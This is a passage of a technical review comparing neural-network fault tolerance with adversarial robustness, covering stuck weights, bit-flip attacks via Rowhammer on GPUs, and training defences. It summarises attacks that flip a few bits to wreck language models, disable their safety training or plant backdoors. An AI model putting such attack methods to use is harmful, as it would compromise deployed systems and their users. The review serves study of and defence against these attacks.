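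The fault objective averages over fault maps, so a rare disastrous map counts only in proportion to its probability. The adversarial objective uses only the loss from the worst change δ, however unusual that change is. Fasfous and colleagues cite an attack that ruined a network by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. They put the probability of hitting those bits by chance at about 10⁻⁹⁵, so no experiment with random faults would find them. The two fields were never fully separate, however. According to *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), some early researchers achieved fault tolerance with methods similar to adversarial training.

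A stuck weight is the same for every input, while an attacker can compute a new change for each one. Suppose one disturbance makes the network get only image A wrong, and another only image B. An attacker who can choose a disturbance for each image can make the network get both wrong, but applying either disturbance to both images causes only one error. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) makes a similar point about training with deliberately altered weights, where one alteration shared by a batch of examples is weaker than a separate one for each example.

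Geometry also limits what a shared disturbance can do. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a single matrix can push any one input in any direction, but has to be large to push two nearby inputs in different directions. For example, if two inputs of length 1 are 0.01 apart, and the matrix pushes them by 0.1 each in perpendicular directions, the pushes differ by 0.14. The matrix therefore has to stretch a difference of 0.01 by a factor of 14. A factor of 0.1 is enough to push only one of the inputs by 0.1.

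The errors also differ in size. An adversarial change typically alters many pixels slightly, while a stuck high bit can move a few weights across most of their range. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports that weights rounded to 8 bits had about 2,300 times the power (mean squared size) of the rounding errors. With 1% of the bits wrong, the errors had slightly more power than the weights. Some attacks, however, change only a few pixels by a large amount, and noise in analog chips shifts every weight a little.

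### What can be repaired

A permanent fault stays in place, so engineers can find it and work around it. They can also add redundancy without finding it. *XBTorch* (2026), a paper on software for simulating memristor crossbars, tested a method that stores each layer's weights several times and combines the copies. With 20% of the devices stuck, this raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%, within five points of the fault-free result. *STAR* (2026) adds a repair term to the learning rule, inspired by astrocytes, brain cells that support neurons. In simulations, it recovered accuracy at fault rates where ordinary retraining failed.

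Repairs made for one set of faults can fail on another. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, a network trained on one fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of its bits misclassified 7.4% of images when it had those errors and 61.6% when it had as many errors in random places. Another network, trained without limits on the size of its weights, got worse when some of its errors were removed, apparently because it had come to rely on them. It misclassified 7.9% of images when 2.5% of its bits were wrong, but 14.1% when only 1% were wrong, with all the errors taken from the same pattern.

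An adversarial input produces the same wrong answer on any sound chip running the same network, so there is no hardware fault to repair. Running the input on a second chip can therefore help distinguish an adversarial input from a hardware fault. A defender can try to filter out suspicious inputs or retrain the network on them, but the attacker can respond by changing the input in a different way.

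### Four kinds of disturbance

Disturbances to either weights or inputs can be accidental or deliberate. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for accidental errors in inputs. The measure suggests an upper limit on the network's mean squared error for a given amount of noise. This limit holds with high probability, and calculating it doesn't require looking inside the network.

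| | By chance | Chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stuck memristors simulated in *XBTorch* | The 13 bit flips cited by Fasfous and colleagues |
| Inputs | The random noise studied by Levene and Harris | The digits that Dangarikar and Merkel altered by up to 0.3 per pixel |

Fault tolerance usually refers to withstanding random changes to a network's weights, and adversarial robustness to withstanding changes to its inputs that an attacker chooses. The two therefore differ in both where the changes occur and how they are chosen. If a network does well on one and badly on the other, that result alone doesn't show which difference is responsible. To find out, researchers also need to test attacker-chosen changes to the weights and random changes to the inputs.

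### Neither property implies the other

Two simple classifiers show that a network can be fault tolerant without being adversarially robust, and vice versa. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The score for "no" is always 0, so when "yes" is correct, the margin equals the sum. One classifier depends on 10,000 small weights, while the other depends on a single large one.

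| | Spread-out classifier | Single-weight classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,000 of size 0.01 | One of 1 |
| Inputs | 10,000 of size 0.05, with signs matching the weights | One of 5 |
| Margin | 5 | 5 |
| Margin after the worst change of 0.06 to every input | −1 | 4.94 |
| Margin when each weight has a 10% chance of being stuck at zero | About 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.015 | 5 on 90% of chips, 0 on the other 10% |

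In the spread-out classifier, the attacker moves every input by 0.06 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the sum by 0.0006, so 10,000 of them lower it by 6, which flips the answer. Stuck weights do little damage because each product contributes just 0.0005 to the margin. By the earlier formula, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000 × 0.0005² = 0.000225, so the standard deviation is 0.015. The attack barely affects the single-weight classifier, but on one chip in ten that classifier loses its only weight and can't classify inputs.

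The two calculations depend on different features of the weights. The worst input change lowers the margin by ε Σ|wᵢ|, where Σ|wᵢ| is 100 for the spread-out classifier and 1 for the other. The variance from stuck weights is small when many products contribute equally to the margin. Many small weights can therefore add up to a large sum, which helps an attacker, even though a fault in any one of them does little harm.

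The example depends on how we measure the input change. A change of 0.06 to each input is enough to reverse the signs of all the spread-out classifier's inputs, because each of them is smaller than 0.06. If we instead measure the length of the whole change, the two classifiers are equally robust. Both have a weight vector of length 1 and an input vector of length 5, so an attack of length 0.6 lowers either margin by 0.6. They still differ completely in fault tolerance, so adversarial robustness doesn't ensure fault tolerance.

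Under this measure, a classifier can also tolerate stuck weights without being robust to attack. If the spread-out classifier's weights are made ten times as large and its inputs a tenth of the size, every product stays the same, so weights stuck at zero do no more harm than before. But the weight vector now has length 10, so an attack of length 0.6 lowers the margin by 6.

### When a fault acts like an input change

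The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If faults change the matrix to W + D, the layer's sums become

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

If the weights are sound and the input changes by d, the sums become

W(x + d) = Wx + Wd

If Wd = Dx, the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases and gives the same answer. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares these two terms to explain why training against weight changes might also help against input changes.

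The unit from the beginning of the report has weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 and inputs of 0.5, 2 and 1. When its second weight sticks at zero, D is (0, 0.3, 0), so Dx is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the sum rises from −0.1 to 0.5. Changing the inputs by d₁, d₂ and d₃ has the same effect if 0.8d₁ − 0.3d₂ + 0.1d₃ = 0.6. The solution that keeps the largest change as small as possible is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), because the sizes of the weights add up to 1.2 and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A guarantee against changes of up to 0.1 per input therefore wouldn't cover this fault.

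The input change equivalent to a permanent fault also depends on the input, and can be small for some inputs and large for others. If the second input were 0.2 instead of 2, a change of 0.05 per input would be enough, and the same guarantee would cover the fault. If the second input were 0, the fault would have no effect.

Some faults have no equivalent input change. Suppose two units read the same single input of 1, each with a weight of 1. If one weight sticks at zero, the sums become 0 and 1. Changing the input can't produce this result, because two working units with equal weights always have equal sums. In general, Wd = Dx has one equation per unit and one unknown per input. A layer of 128 units reading the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit may well have a solution for every fault, but a layer with more units than inputs usually doesn't. Even when a solution exists, it may require pixel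 values outside the permitted range.

The conversion always works in the other direction, as long as the input isn't zero. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, build their theory on the identity

W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

Any change d to a nonzero input x equals Ax for some matrix A, so adding WA to the weights W has the same effect on the output for that input. However, a hardware fault can only set particular weights to particular values, and adding WA will rarely do that.

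Adversarial robustness can protect against a first-layer fault. If no change of size ε or less to an input alters the network's answer, and Wd = Dx has a solution d no larger than ε that keeps the input valid, the fault can't alter the answer for that input. Both conditions have to hold separately for each input. For a fault in a later layer, the same equation gives a change to that layer's inputs, but the earlier layers may be unable to produce that change from any image.

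### Sensitivity to inputs and to weights

For very small disturbances, the connection is more general. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, compare how fast a network's output f changes with its first-layer weights and with its inputs. If g lists the derivatives of f with respect to the first layer's sums, the two gradients are

∇_W f = g xᵀ and ∇_x f = Wᵀ g

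It follows that

‖∇_x f‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, if ‖W‖ is 2, the input has length 10 and the weight gradient has length 5, the input gradient can't be longer than 1. So a network that is insensitive to small weight changes is also insensitive to small input changes, provided the first-layer weights aren't too large and the input isn't too close to zero.

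Ma and Ying trained two image networks with various step and batch sizes and found a strong correlation between the two sensitivities. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) extends the inequality to networks with several outputs.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose two units have weights of 1 and −1, read the same input, and the network adds their sums. The output is 0 for every input, so no attacker can change it. But if the input is 5 and one weight sticks at zero, the output becomes 5 or −5.

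Gradients also give little information about large errors, because they describe the effect of tiny changes. A stuck weight may move all the way to zero or to the end of its range. The spread-out and single-weight classifiers are equally sensitive as measured by their gradients, with a weight gradient of length 5 and an input gradient of length 1 in both, but only the spread-out classifier still works after losing any single weight.

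Researchers often describe a network's sensitivity to weight changes by how flat its loss is, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. If a network fits its training data exactly, Ma and Ying's inequality implies that a flat loss limits how sensitive the network is to changes in its input, averaged over the training examples.

One difficulty is that some changes to the weights alter the measured flatness but not the network's answers. In many networks, for example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every answer the same. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a version of the result that removes such changes before measuring flatness. It still assumes that the network fits the training data exactly and that no training input is zero.

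A flat loss is weak protection against a determined attacker. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness makes a network robust only near the inputs where one measures it. They also find that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions where the network is confident but wrong.

Even their local guarantee has an error. Opazo (2026) demonstrates it in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* with three training examples that all have an input of 1. Two are labeled "yes" and one is labeled "no", so the best fit gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. At that point the average gradient is zero because the examples' gradients cancel, but the individual gradients are not zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a "yes" example by 0.00232, over 210 times the increase that the published formula allows.

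Opazo corrects the formula by including each example's own gradient. In tests on five image networks, the uncorrected formula overstated the safe distance in 24% of cases. The corrected guarantee covers changes to the features that enter the last layer. Applying it to images also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can enlarge a change.

### Margin bounds for weight changes

A different approach avoids gradients and calculates how much the margin can shrink. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, prove such a limit for the case where every weight in one hidden layer may change by up to ε. The margin between two classes then changes by at most

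ε × A × R × … × R × C

Here A is the total size of the numbers entering the changed layer. Each later hidden layer contributes a factor R, the largest total size of the weights into any one of its units. C is the total difference between the two classes' output weights.

Suppose ε = 0.01, A = 20 and C = 5, and there is one later hidden layer with R = 3. Each sum in the changed layer moves by at most 0.2, each sum in the next layer by at most 0.6, and the margin by at most 3. If the correct class leads every other class by more than this limit, no permitted weight change can alter the answer. A second later layer with R = 3 would raise the limit to 9. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's limits for faulty units grow through the layers in a similar way.

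The proof assumes a network without loops, whose units apply a function that is never negative, never decreases and never has a slope above 1. ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, meets these conditions. The limit holds for one input at a time, because A depends on the input. When weights change in several layers, the calculation adds the layers' contributions and accounts for the larger numbers that earlier errors may produce. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow quickly through the layers, so in practice the method can only handle small weight changes.

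That is a serious restriction for stuck weights. If a weight of 0.5 can stick at zero, ε has to be at least 0.5, and the limit in the example rises from 3 to 150. Most of this increase comes from assuming that every weight in the layer may be wrong by 0.5. If only one weight is stuck and its input is 1, only one sum changes, by 0.5, and the same reasoning limits the change in the margin to 0.5 × 3 × 5 = 7.5. A fault map can therefore give a much tighter guarantee than a general limit on weight changes.

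A network that is less robust to small weight changes can be more tolerant of stuck weights. If every weight may change by 0.01, the spread-out classifier can lose its whole margin of 5, because the absolute values of its inputs add up to 500. The single-weight classifier loses at most 0.05. But only the spread-out classifier tolerates random weights stuck at zero. This is because a change of 0.01 can remove all of a weight of 0.01 but only a hundredth of a weight of 1, whereas a stuck-at-zero fault removes either weight completely.

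*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation to inputs and weights that change together. The combined limit is larger than the sum of the separate ones, because the input error also passes through the altered weights. For example, if a unit has 100 incoming weights with a total size of 3, and each can grow by 0.01, the total can reach 4. The unit can then multiply an incoming error by 4 instead of 3.

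The same factors R and C multiply both kinds of error after the altered layer, so smaller weights in the later layers reduce both limits. But the error from the weights also grows with the numbers entering the altered layer, while the error from the input grows with the weights of the earlier layers.

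## Faults chosen by an attacker

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker flips a small number of the bits that store a network's weights. The errors are in the weights, as with a hardware defect, but the attacker picks the most harmful ones, as with an adversarial input. A network that withstands hundreds of thousands of random bit errors can fail after a few hundred chosen ones, and some networks fail after just one chosen error.

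### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

The best-known attack, from 2019, targeted a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing, after the attacker flipped 13 chosen bits, as *BitFlipScope* (2025) recounts. Flipping 100 randomly chosen bits, out of about 93 million in the weights, lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

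There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to pick 13 bits out of 93 million, so the chance that 13 random failures would hit exactly these bits is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Other sets of 13 would also ruin the network, so the chance that random failures ruin it is higher, but the test with 100 random flips suggests that it is still small.

Attackers can find harmful bits with the same gradients used in training. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when a weight changes, and a bit's position determines how far a flip moves that weight. Together they give a rough estimate of the damage. The effects of random flips partly cancel because some raise the loss and others lower it, whereas the flips an attacker chooses all raise it.

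In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) examined single bit flips in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In most of the networks, 40–50% of the weights were vulnerable, though the figures for the larger networks are estimates from samples. The team explains in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that earlier studies had looked only at best-case or average damage.

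The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because a flipped exponent bit can make a weight enormous, but an enormous negative weight often does no harm. It makes the unit's sum negative, and the network turns negative sums into zero. In one network that let negative sums through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

An attacker hardly needs to choose which bits to flip in such networks. If half the weights have one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting a dangerous bit, and 100 random flips have a 79% chance of hitting at least one. Hong and colleagues found that storing the weights in very short formats cut the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1–2% in digit-recognition networks. The ResNet-18 already had 8-bit weights, which explains why random flips did so little damage and why the attacker needed 13 flips instead of one.

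### Language models and GPU memory

Attackers don't need more flips to break language models than image classifiers, even though language models have far more weights. *BitFlipScope* cites an attack in which three flips lowered the score of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with eight billion weights from 67.3% to 0%. *SBFA* (2025) reduced the accuracy of several language models to nearly zero with a single flip. The critical bits were spread over many layers and types of parameter, so protecting only the super weight that Yu and colleagues identified would not be enough.

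Another attack, described in *SilentStriker* (2025), left the model's text almost as natural as before but sharply reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems. It took 20 flips in a Llama 3.1 model with 8-bit weights and 40 with 4-bit weights. *TFL* (2026) cites an attack that disabled language models' safety training with fewer than 25 flips, so that they produced harmful content.

Most of these figures are based on the assumption that the attacker can flip any bit, which isn't possible in real memory. The usual method, Rowhammer, disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and only some cells flip. Fei (2026) points out in *ROBBIN* that every memory chip has its own set of weak cells, and that attacks that ignore them are unreliable. An attack that did take them into account altered the weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker sets off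 by putting a particular trigger in the input. On three memory chips, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia GPUs and lowered the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. Switching on error correction stopped it. *GPUThor* (2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips on four workstation GPUs, enough to defeat error correction. The code on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a protected block and detects two, but three wrong bits can look the same as one, causing the code to change a bit that was correct.

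Error correction still limits what the attacker achieves. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a day-long attack on one card with error correction caused 11 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one silent error. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU, so crashes were much more common than altered data. However, the researchers also used Rowhammer to take full control of the host computer. Someone with that control could overwrite the weights, and error correction would treat the new values as valid.

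*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights on an Nvidia platform. The altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says the change takes under a minute, while Nvidia replies that strong protection of memory access blocks this kind of attack. Both may be right, since the speed of the change doesn't show how hard it is to get access.

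### Training against random and chosen flips

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* compares three defences in small image networks with whole-number weights.

The simplest defense is weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range during training, for example from −0.05 to 0.05. Minimizing the loss pushes the network toward confident answers, and with small weights it can be confident only if many weights support the same answer, so losing a few matters less. Shrinking all the weights would not help by itself, because the errors would shrink in proportion.

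The researchers tested this explanation by training a clipped network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. With 1% of its bits flipped at random, this network had an error rate of 29.4%, compared with 13.1% for a clipped network that aimed for 100% confidence and 32.1% for one without clipping. Clipping lost most of its benefit when the network no longer aimed for full confidence, as expected if the explanation is right.

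The second defence adds random bit errors. At each training step, the program computes one gradient with the sound weights and another with randomly flipped bits, then uses both for the update. The third replaces the random flips with harmful ones. It applies the logic of adversarial training to the weights:

minimise over W: E_data [ max over at most k flips of loss( f(x; W with flips), t ) ]

The table shows the error rate after an attack with the given number of chosen flips. Guessing gives an error rate of about 90%.

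| Training | CIFAR-10, 160 flips | CIFAR-10, 320 flips | CIFAR-10, 640 flips | MNIST, 80 flips | MNIST, 160 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Clipping only | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Clipping and random flips | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% | 10.1% | 69.9% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 28.3% |

Training on random flips protected the networks from small attacks about as well as training on flips chosen by an attacker. The researchers found this surprising, because training on random noise in the inputs generally gives little protection against adversarial inputs. They attribute the result to the amount of damage the random flips do. Flipping 2% of the bits in the CIFAR-10 network causes about 880,000 errors, 110,000 of them in the highest bit of a weight, while the attacker is limited to a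 few hundred.

The protection failed as the attacks grew. On MNIST, 160 chosen flips raised the error rate of the network trained on random flips to 69.9%, more than twice that of the network trained on chosen flips. On CIFAR-10, 640 chosen flips defeated every defence. A similar network, also trained on random flips, misclassified only 8.7% of images when 1.5% of its bits were flipped at random, about 1,000 times as many flips as in the CIFAR-10 attack.

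All these error rates depend on how good the attack is. With 320 flips, an older attack raised the clipped CIFAR-10 network's error rate only to 25.0%, while the new one raised it to 60.8%. Even the new attack does not find the worst case. It did more damage when limited to a single layer than when it could use the whole network, although the unrestricted version could have chosen the same bits.

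Defences against bit flips, like defences against adversarial inputs, have failed against improved attacks. Yao and Fan, in *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, present a method that restricts weights to two values, which forces the attacker to make 19 times as many flips in one network and 480 times as many in another. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports that an improved attack broke a network with this defence in 35 flips, down from 541.

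### What learning theory proves

In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) ask how many training examples a learner needs to find a fault-tolerant model. The learner chooses a model from a fixed class, such as all networks with the same design but different weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's average loss under faults must be within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

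For random faults, about (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, the same bound as for learning without faults. A model with random faults behaves like an average of several models from the class, and averaging doesn't make the class harder to learn.

A learner can need many more examples if an attacker can pick the most harmful of B possible faults separately for every input. Wu and colleagues prove that the number needed can grow in proportion to B, even when V is 1. Their proof uses 3B inputs, of which only 2B ever occur, and the right answer is always "no". Each model has B weak inputs, where some fault makes it answer "yes". The best model is the one whose weak inputs never occur. A learner with B examples has seen at most half of the inputs that do occur, so it can't reliably identify that model, and on average its choice fails at least a quarter of the time.

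This looks hopeless for neural networks. An attacker who may set any of 100 weights to zero has 2¹⁰⁰ possible faults, or about 10³⁰. But Wu and colleagues prove a much better limit for networks whose units output 1 if their sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With d inputs, L layers and N units per layer, the number of examples needed is at most about

(dLN³ + L²N⁴ + d²N² + log(1/δ))/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of possible faults doesn't appear. The proof relies on the fact that, for a single unit, setting a weight to zero has the same effect as setting its input to zero. A fault in the weights thus becomes a change to the inputs, and the number of ways a unit can respond to a given set of inputs is limited.

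The formula is still far from practical. For 784 inputs, three layers of 100 units and ε = 0.1, it gives about 10¹² examples, while MNIST has 60,000 for training. That figure is an upper limit, so the true number may be much lower.

The theorems also compare the learner only with the best model in the class. If every model in the class fails under attack, learning can succeed by this standard and still produce a useless network. The result for random faults therefore shows only that they don't increase the number of examples needed, and the faults may still do harm.

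An attacker who can choose a new fault for each input is stronger than the attacker in most hardware attacks, where altered weights stay in place for many inputs. Wu and colleagues mention a variant in which the attacker changes the model once, at the start. The altered model still belongs to the same class, so ordinary learning theory applies and the number of possible faults no longer matters.

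### What a good average says about security

Good average accuracy under random defects shows that harmful combinations of errors are rare, which helps against an attacker who can flip bits but can't choose which ones. It is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can choose, because thousands of random injections can easily miss the few bits that matter, such as those in a language model's super weight.

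A network that fails on average under random bit flips will also fail under the same number of flips chosen by an attacker to do the most harm, because the worst set of flips is always at least as harmful as the average one.

A claim about security needs a separate measurement of the error rate under the strongest known attack, stating how many bits the attacker flips and which bits the attacker can reach. This gives only a lower limit on the possible damage, because someone may later find a better attack.

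### Detection and repair

A fault chosen by an attacker is often temporary. The memory cell still works, so an operator can repair the network by reloading the weights from a trusted copy. Retraining around a known fault map makes sense only for a permanent defect, since an attacker can flip different bits the next time.

The two kinds of fault also require different tests. A memory test finds stuck cells by writing known values and reading them back. It would miss an attacker's flip, because it overwrites the flipped bit and the cell itself still works. To catch the flip, the software has to repeatedly compare a checksum of the stored weights with one from a trusted copy while the model is in use. Checking the model's answers is less reliable, since a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs high and *SilentStriker* leaves the text fluent.

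Although the flips are temporary, the weak cells that allow them are a lasting property of the chip. A defender could in principle map these cells and store the weights elsewhere, but on the most vulnerable card in the *GPUThor* tests, roughly one bit in 20,000 flipped, which would leave few large blocks of safe memory. *GPUThor* instead recommends that operators avoid sharing a GPU between customers, restrict untrusted programs and watch the error-correction counters for sudden increases.

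## Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

In experiments that measured both kinds of robustness, adversarial training usually made networks less tolerant of hardware faults. Networks trained with faults sometimes resist altered inputs better, but the gain may have other causes. Almost all of these experiments used small image classifiers, and only a few used stuck weights.

### Does adversarial training harm fault tolerance?

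Duddu and colleagues were among the first to ask whether one kind of robustness brings the other. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for answering differently when an image is slightly altered. Most of their evidence is the gap between training and test accuracy, which doesn't measure how well a network tolerates hardware faults. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 9.26 percentage points after ordinary training and 17.22 after adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gap hardly changed, from 8.60 to 8.83 in one network and from 8.01 to 8.86 in another.

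The gap also depended on the strength of the attacks used in training. When each pixel could change by at most 2/255 instead of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 8.19, smaller than the ordinarily trained network's. By this measure, mild adversarial training would slightly improve fault tolerance.

They did inject faults in one experiment. Raising the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90% lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 26.93%, compared with 1.14% for a network trained with Tikhonov regularization, a standard safeguard against overfitting. The comparison didn't include an ordinarily trained network, so we can't tell whether adversarial training reduced fault tolerance or regularization improved it. Both figures also exclude any accuracy lost before half of the parameters were stuck.

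Fasfous and colleagues provide much better evidence. They put an accelerator with 64 multipliers on a reconfigurable chip and added a circuit that flips bits in the numbers entering the multipliers. Running two image networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit numbers, they flipped one of the three highest bits of either the weights or the activations. The flips affected a quarter, half or all of the multipliers, at intervals ranging from every 10th to every 500th computation. They tested each of the 90 combinations on 10,000 images, for 900,000 trials per network and roughly ten million in total.

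They counted an answer as a failure if it differed from the one the same network gave without flips. The table gives the averages, including those for strong weight decay, a remedy explained in the next part.

| Network and training | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy under attack, no flips | Failures, weight flips | Failures, activation flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary | 92.03% | 1.04% | 19% | 39% |
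| ResNet-20, adversarial | 81.58% | 72.85% | 30% | 64% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial with strong weight decay | 77.72% | 70.36% | 33% | 47% |
| ResNet-56, ordinary | 92.94% | 4.53% | 17% | 28% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial | 82.71% | 72.72% | 30% | 56% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial with strong weight decay | 83.37% | 74.72% | 31% | 42% |

Over all 90 combinations, adversarial training raised the failure rate from 29% to 47% in ResNet-20 and from 22% to 43% in ResNet-56. The settings were deliberately harsh, so these rates don't predict how often a real chip would fail. The comparison between networks is more useful, but the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate to begin with. They also probably had narrower margins on many images, which would make any disturbance more likely to change an answer.

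Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, found a similar trade-off with random bit flips in stored weights. To make a network resist attacks, they remove the lowest bits of every pixel, which barely changes the image's appearance, and penalise the network if its scores change. This training uses no adversarial examples. Afterwards, a ResNet-18 withstood attacks better but lost more accuracy to bit flips than the original network. They compare the stages of training in this way for only one of their four networks.

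Dangarikar and Merkel made the most direct test with stuck weights by injecting the faults into both adversarially and ordinarily trained networks. In their MNIST network with three convolutional layers, the two training methods give different accuracy after about 20% of the weights are stuck at zero. With 40% stuck, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.41% accuracy, down from 98.35%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 31.10 points.

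Another of their results suggests that chance can move such an average a long way. When they removed the smallest 40% of the weights and retrained the network before injecting faults, it averaged 93.60% at the same fault rate. Removing 20% or 80% instead gave 80.89% and 72.36%. They don't claim that any level of pruning is best, and the results vary too much to support such a claim. The comparison with ordinary training is also flawed because the adversarially trained network had five extra epochs on top of the usual ten, so some of its fragility may come from longer training.

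Training for one kind of robustness also brought little or none of the other when the weight changes were worst-case. Tsai and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and attacked the inputs and weights together, shifting every weight by a small amount in the most harmful direction. The adversarially trained network was less robust to the weight changes than the standard one. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly better than the standard one against altered images. These weight changes are closer to a bit-flip attack than to a manufacturing defect.

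### Why it might do so

#### Wider ranges and larger errors

Fasfous and colleagues attribute the harm to the quantization scale. Adversarial training exposes a network to pixel patterns that ordinary images don't contain, and they argue that the range of its weights and activations widens in response. The 8-bit format has only 256 values to cover that range, so a wider range requires a larger scale. In some layers of their adversarially trained networks, the scale was about seven times as large as after ordinary training.

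Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. A scale of 0.01 is then enough, and a weight of 0.21 is stored as the integer 21, or 00010101. If the largest weight in another network is 8.89, its scale has to be 0.07, and the same 0.21 is stored as 3, or 00000011. Flipping the bit worth 64 adds 0.64 to the weight in the first network and 4.48 in the second. With an input of 1 and a margin of 2, the first network still gives the right answer, while the second can get it wrong.

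A bit stuck at 1 in that position would cause the same two errors, and a bit stuck at 0 would cause none. The reasoning also applies to memristors, where a device stuck at one end of its range can shift a weight further when the range of weights is wider.

The example works only because the margin stayed at 2. If every weight in a single layer were seven times as large, the margin would grow to 14 and the larger error would do no more harm than the smaller one did. This is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that weight clipping doesn't help merely by shrinking the weights. The harm should therefore depend on how wide the range is compared with the typical weight and the margin, which the scale alone doesn't show.

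Fasfous and colleagues' own data fit this qualification. They removed batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, from an ordinarily trained ResNet-20. One layer's scale became 211 times as large, but the failure rate rose only from 29% to 60%. Adversarial training increased the scale far less and still raised the failure rate to 47%.

Their remedy is a more direct test of the explanation. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

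total loss = ordinary loss + α × penalty on the size of the weights

They raised α from 0.0004 to 0.05 during adversarial training, which brought the scales of the convolutional layers back to about their ordinary level. In ResNet-56, failures from activation flips then fell from 56% to 42%, which is the paper's headline 25% improvement in fault resilience. But failures from weight flips rose slightly in both networks.

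The scale seems to explain part of the harm from faulty activations, since restoring it closed half of the difference between ordinary and adversarial training in ResNet-56 and about two-thirds in ResNet-20. It explains little of the harm from faulty weights, because restoring it should have reduced those failures too. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that the learned parameters in batch normalisation kept some scales large, because weight decay doesn't shrink those parameters directly. That could explain some of what remains, but they didn't test it.

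The scale can't explain Dangarikar and Merkel's result at all, because they used floating-point weights. A weight of 0.21 that sticks at zero is wrong by 0.21 whatever the scale.

#### A boundary that suits only the intact weights

Dangarikar and Merkel propose a different explanation, based on the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. Adversarial training pushes this boundary away from the training examples. Losing weights then moves the boundary and may bring it close to the examples again.

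The decision threshold that best resists altered inputs can be a poor choice against stuck weights. For example, suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and every input is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weighted sums are then 1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 is best against an attacker, because both classes can withstand any change below 0.5 per input. With a threshold of 0.3, the "no" class withstands only changes below 0.3. But weights stuck at zero lower the "yes" sum and leave the "no" sum at 0, so the lower threshold tolerates more of them. The threshold of 0.5 fails once half the weights are stuck, and the threshold of 0.3 fails only when 70% are.

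Their measurements offer some indirect support. The attack lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the intact network and by 9.9 points with 40% of the weights stuck at zero. The drop was also larger at all four levels of pruning. These results would be expected if the boundary had moved closer to the images. However, the boundary of an ordinarily trained network would move as well, and they don't show that it moves less. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis.

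#### Overfitting

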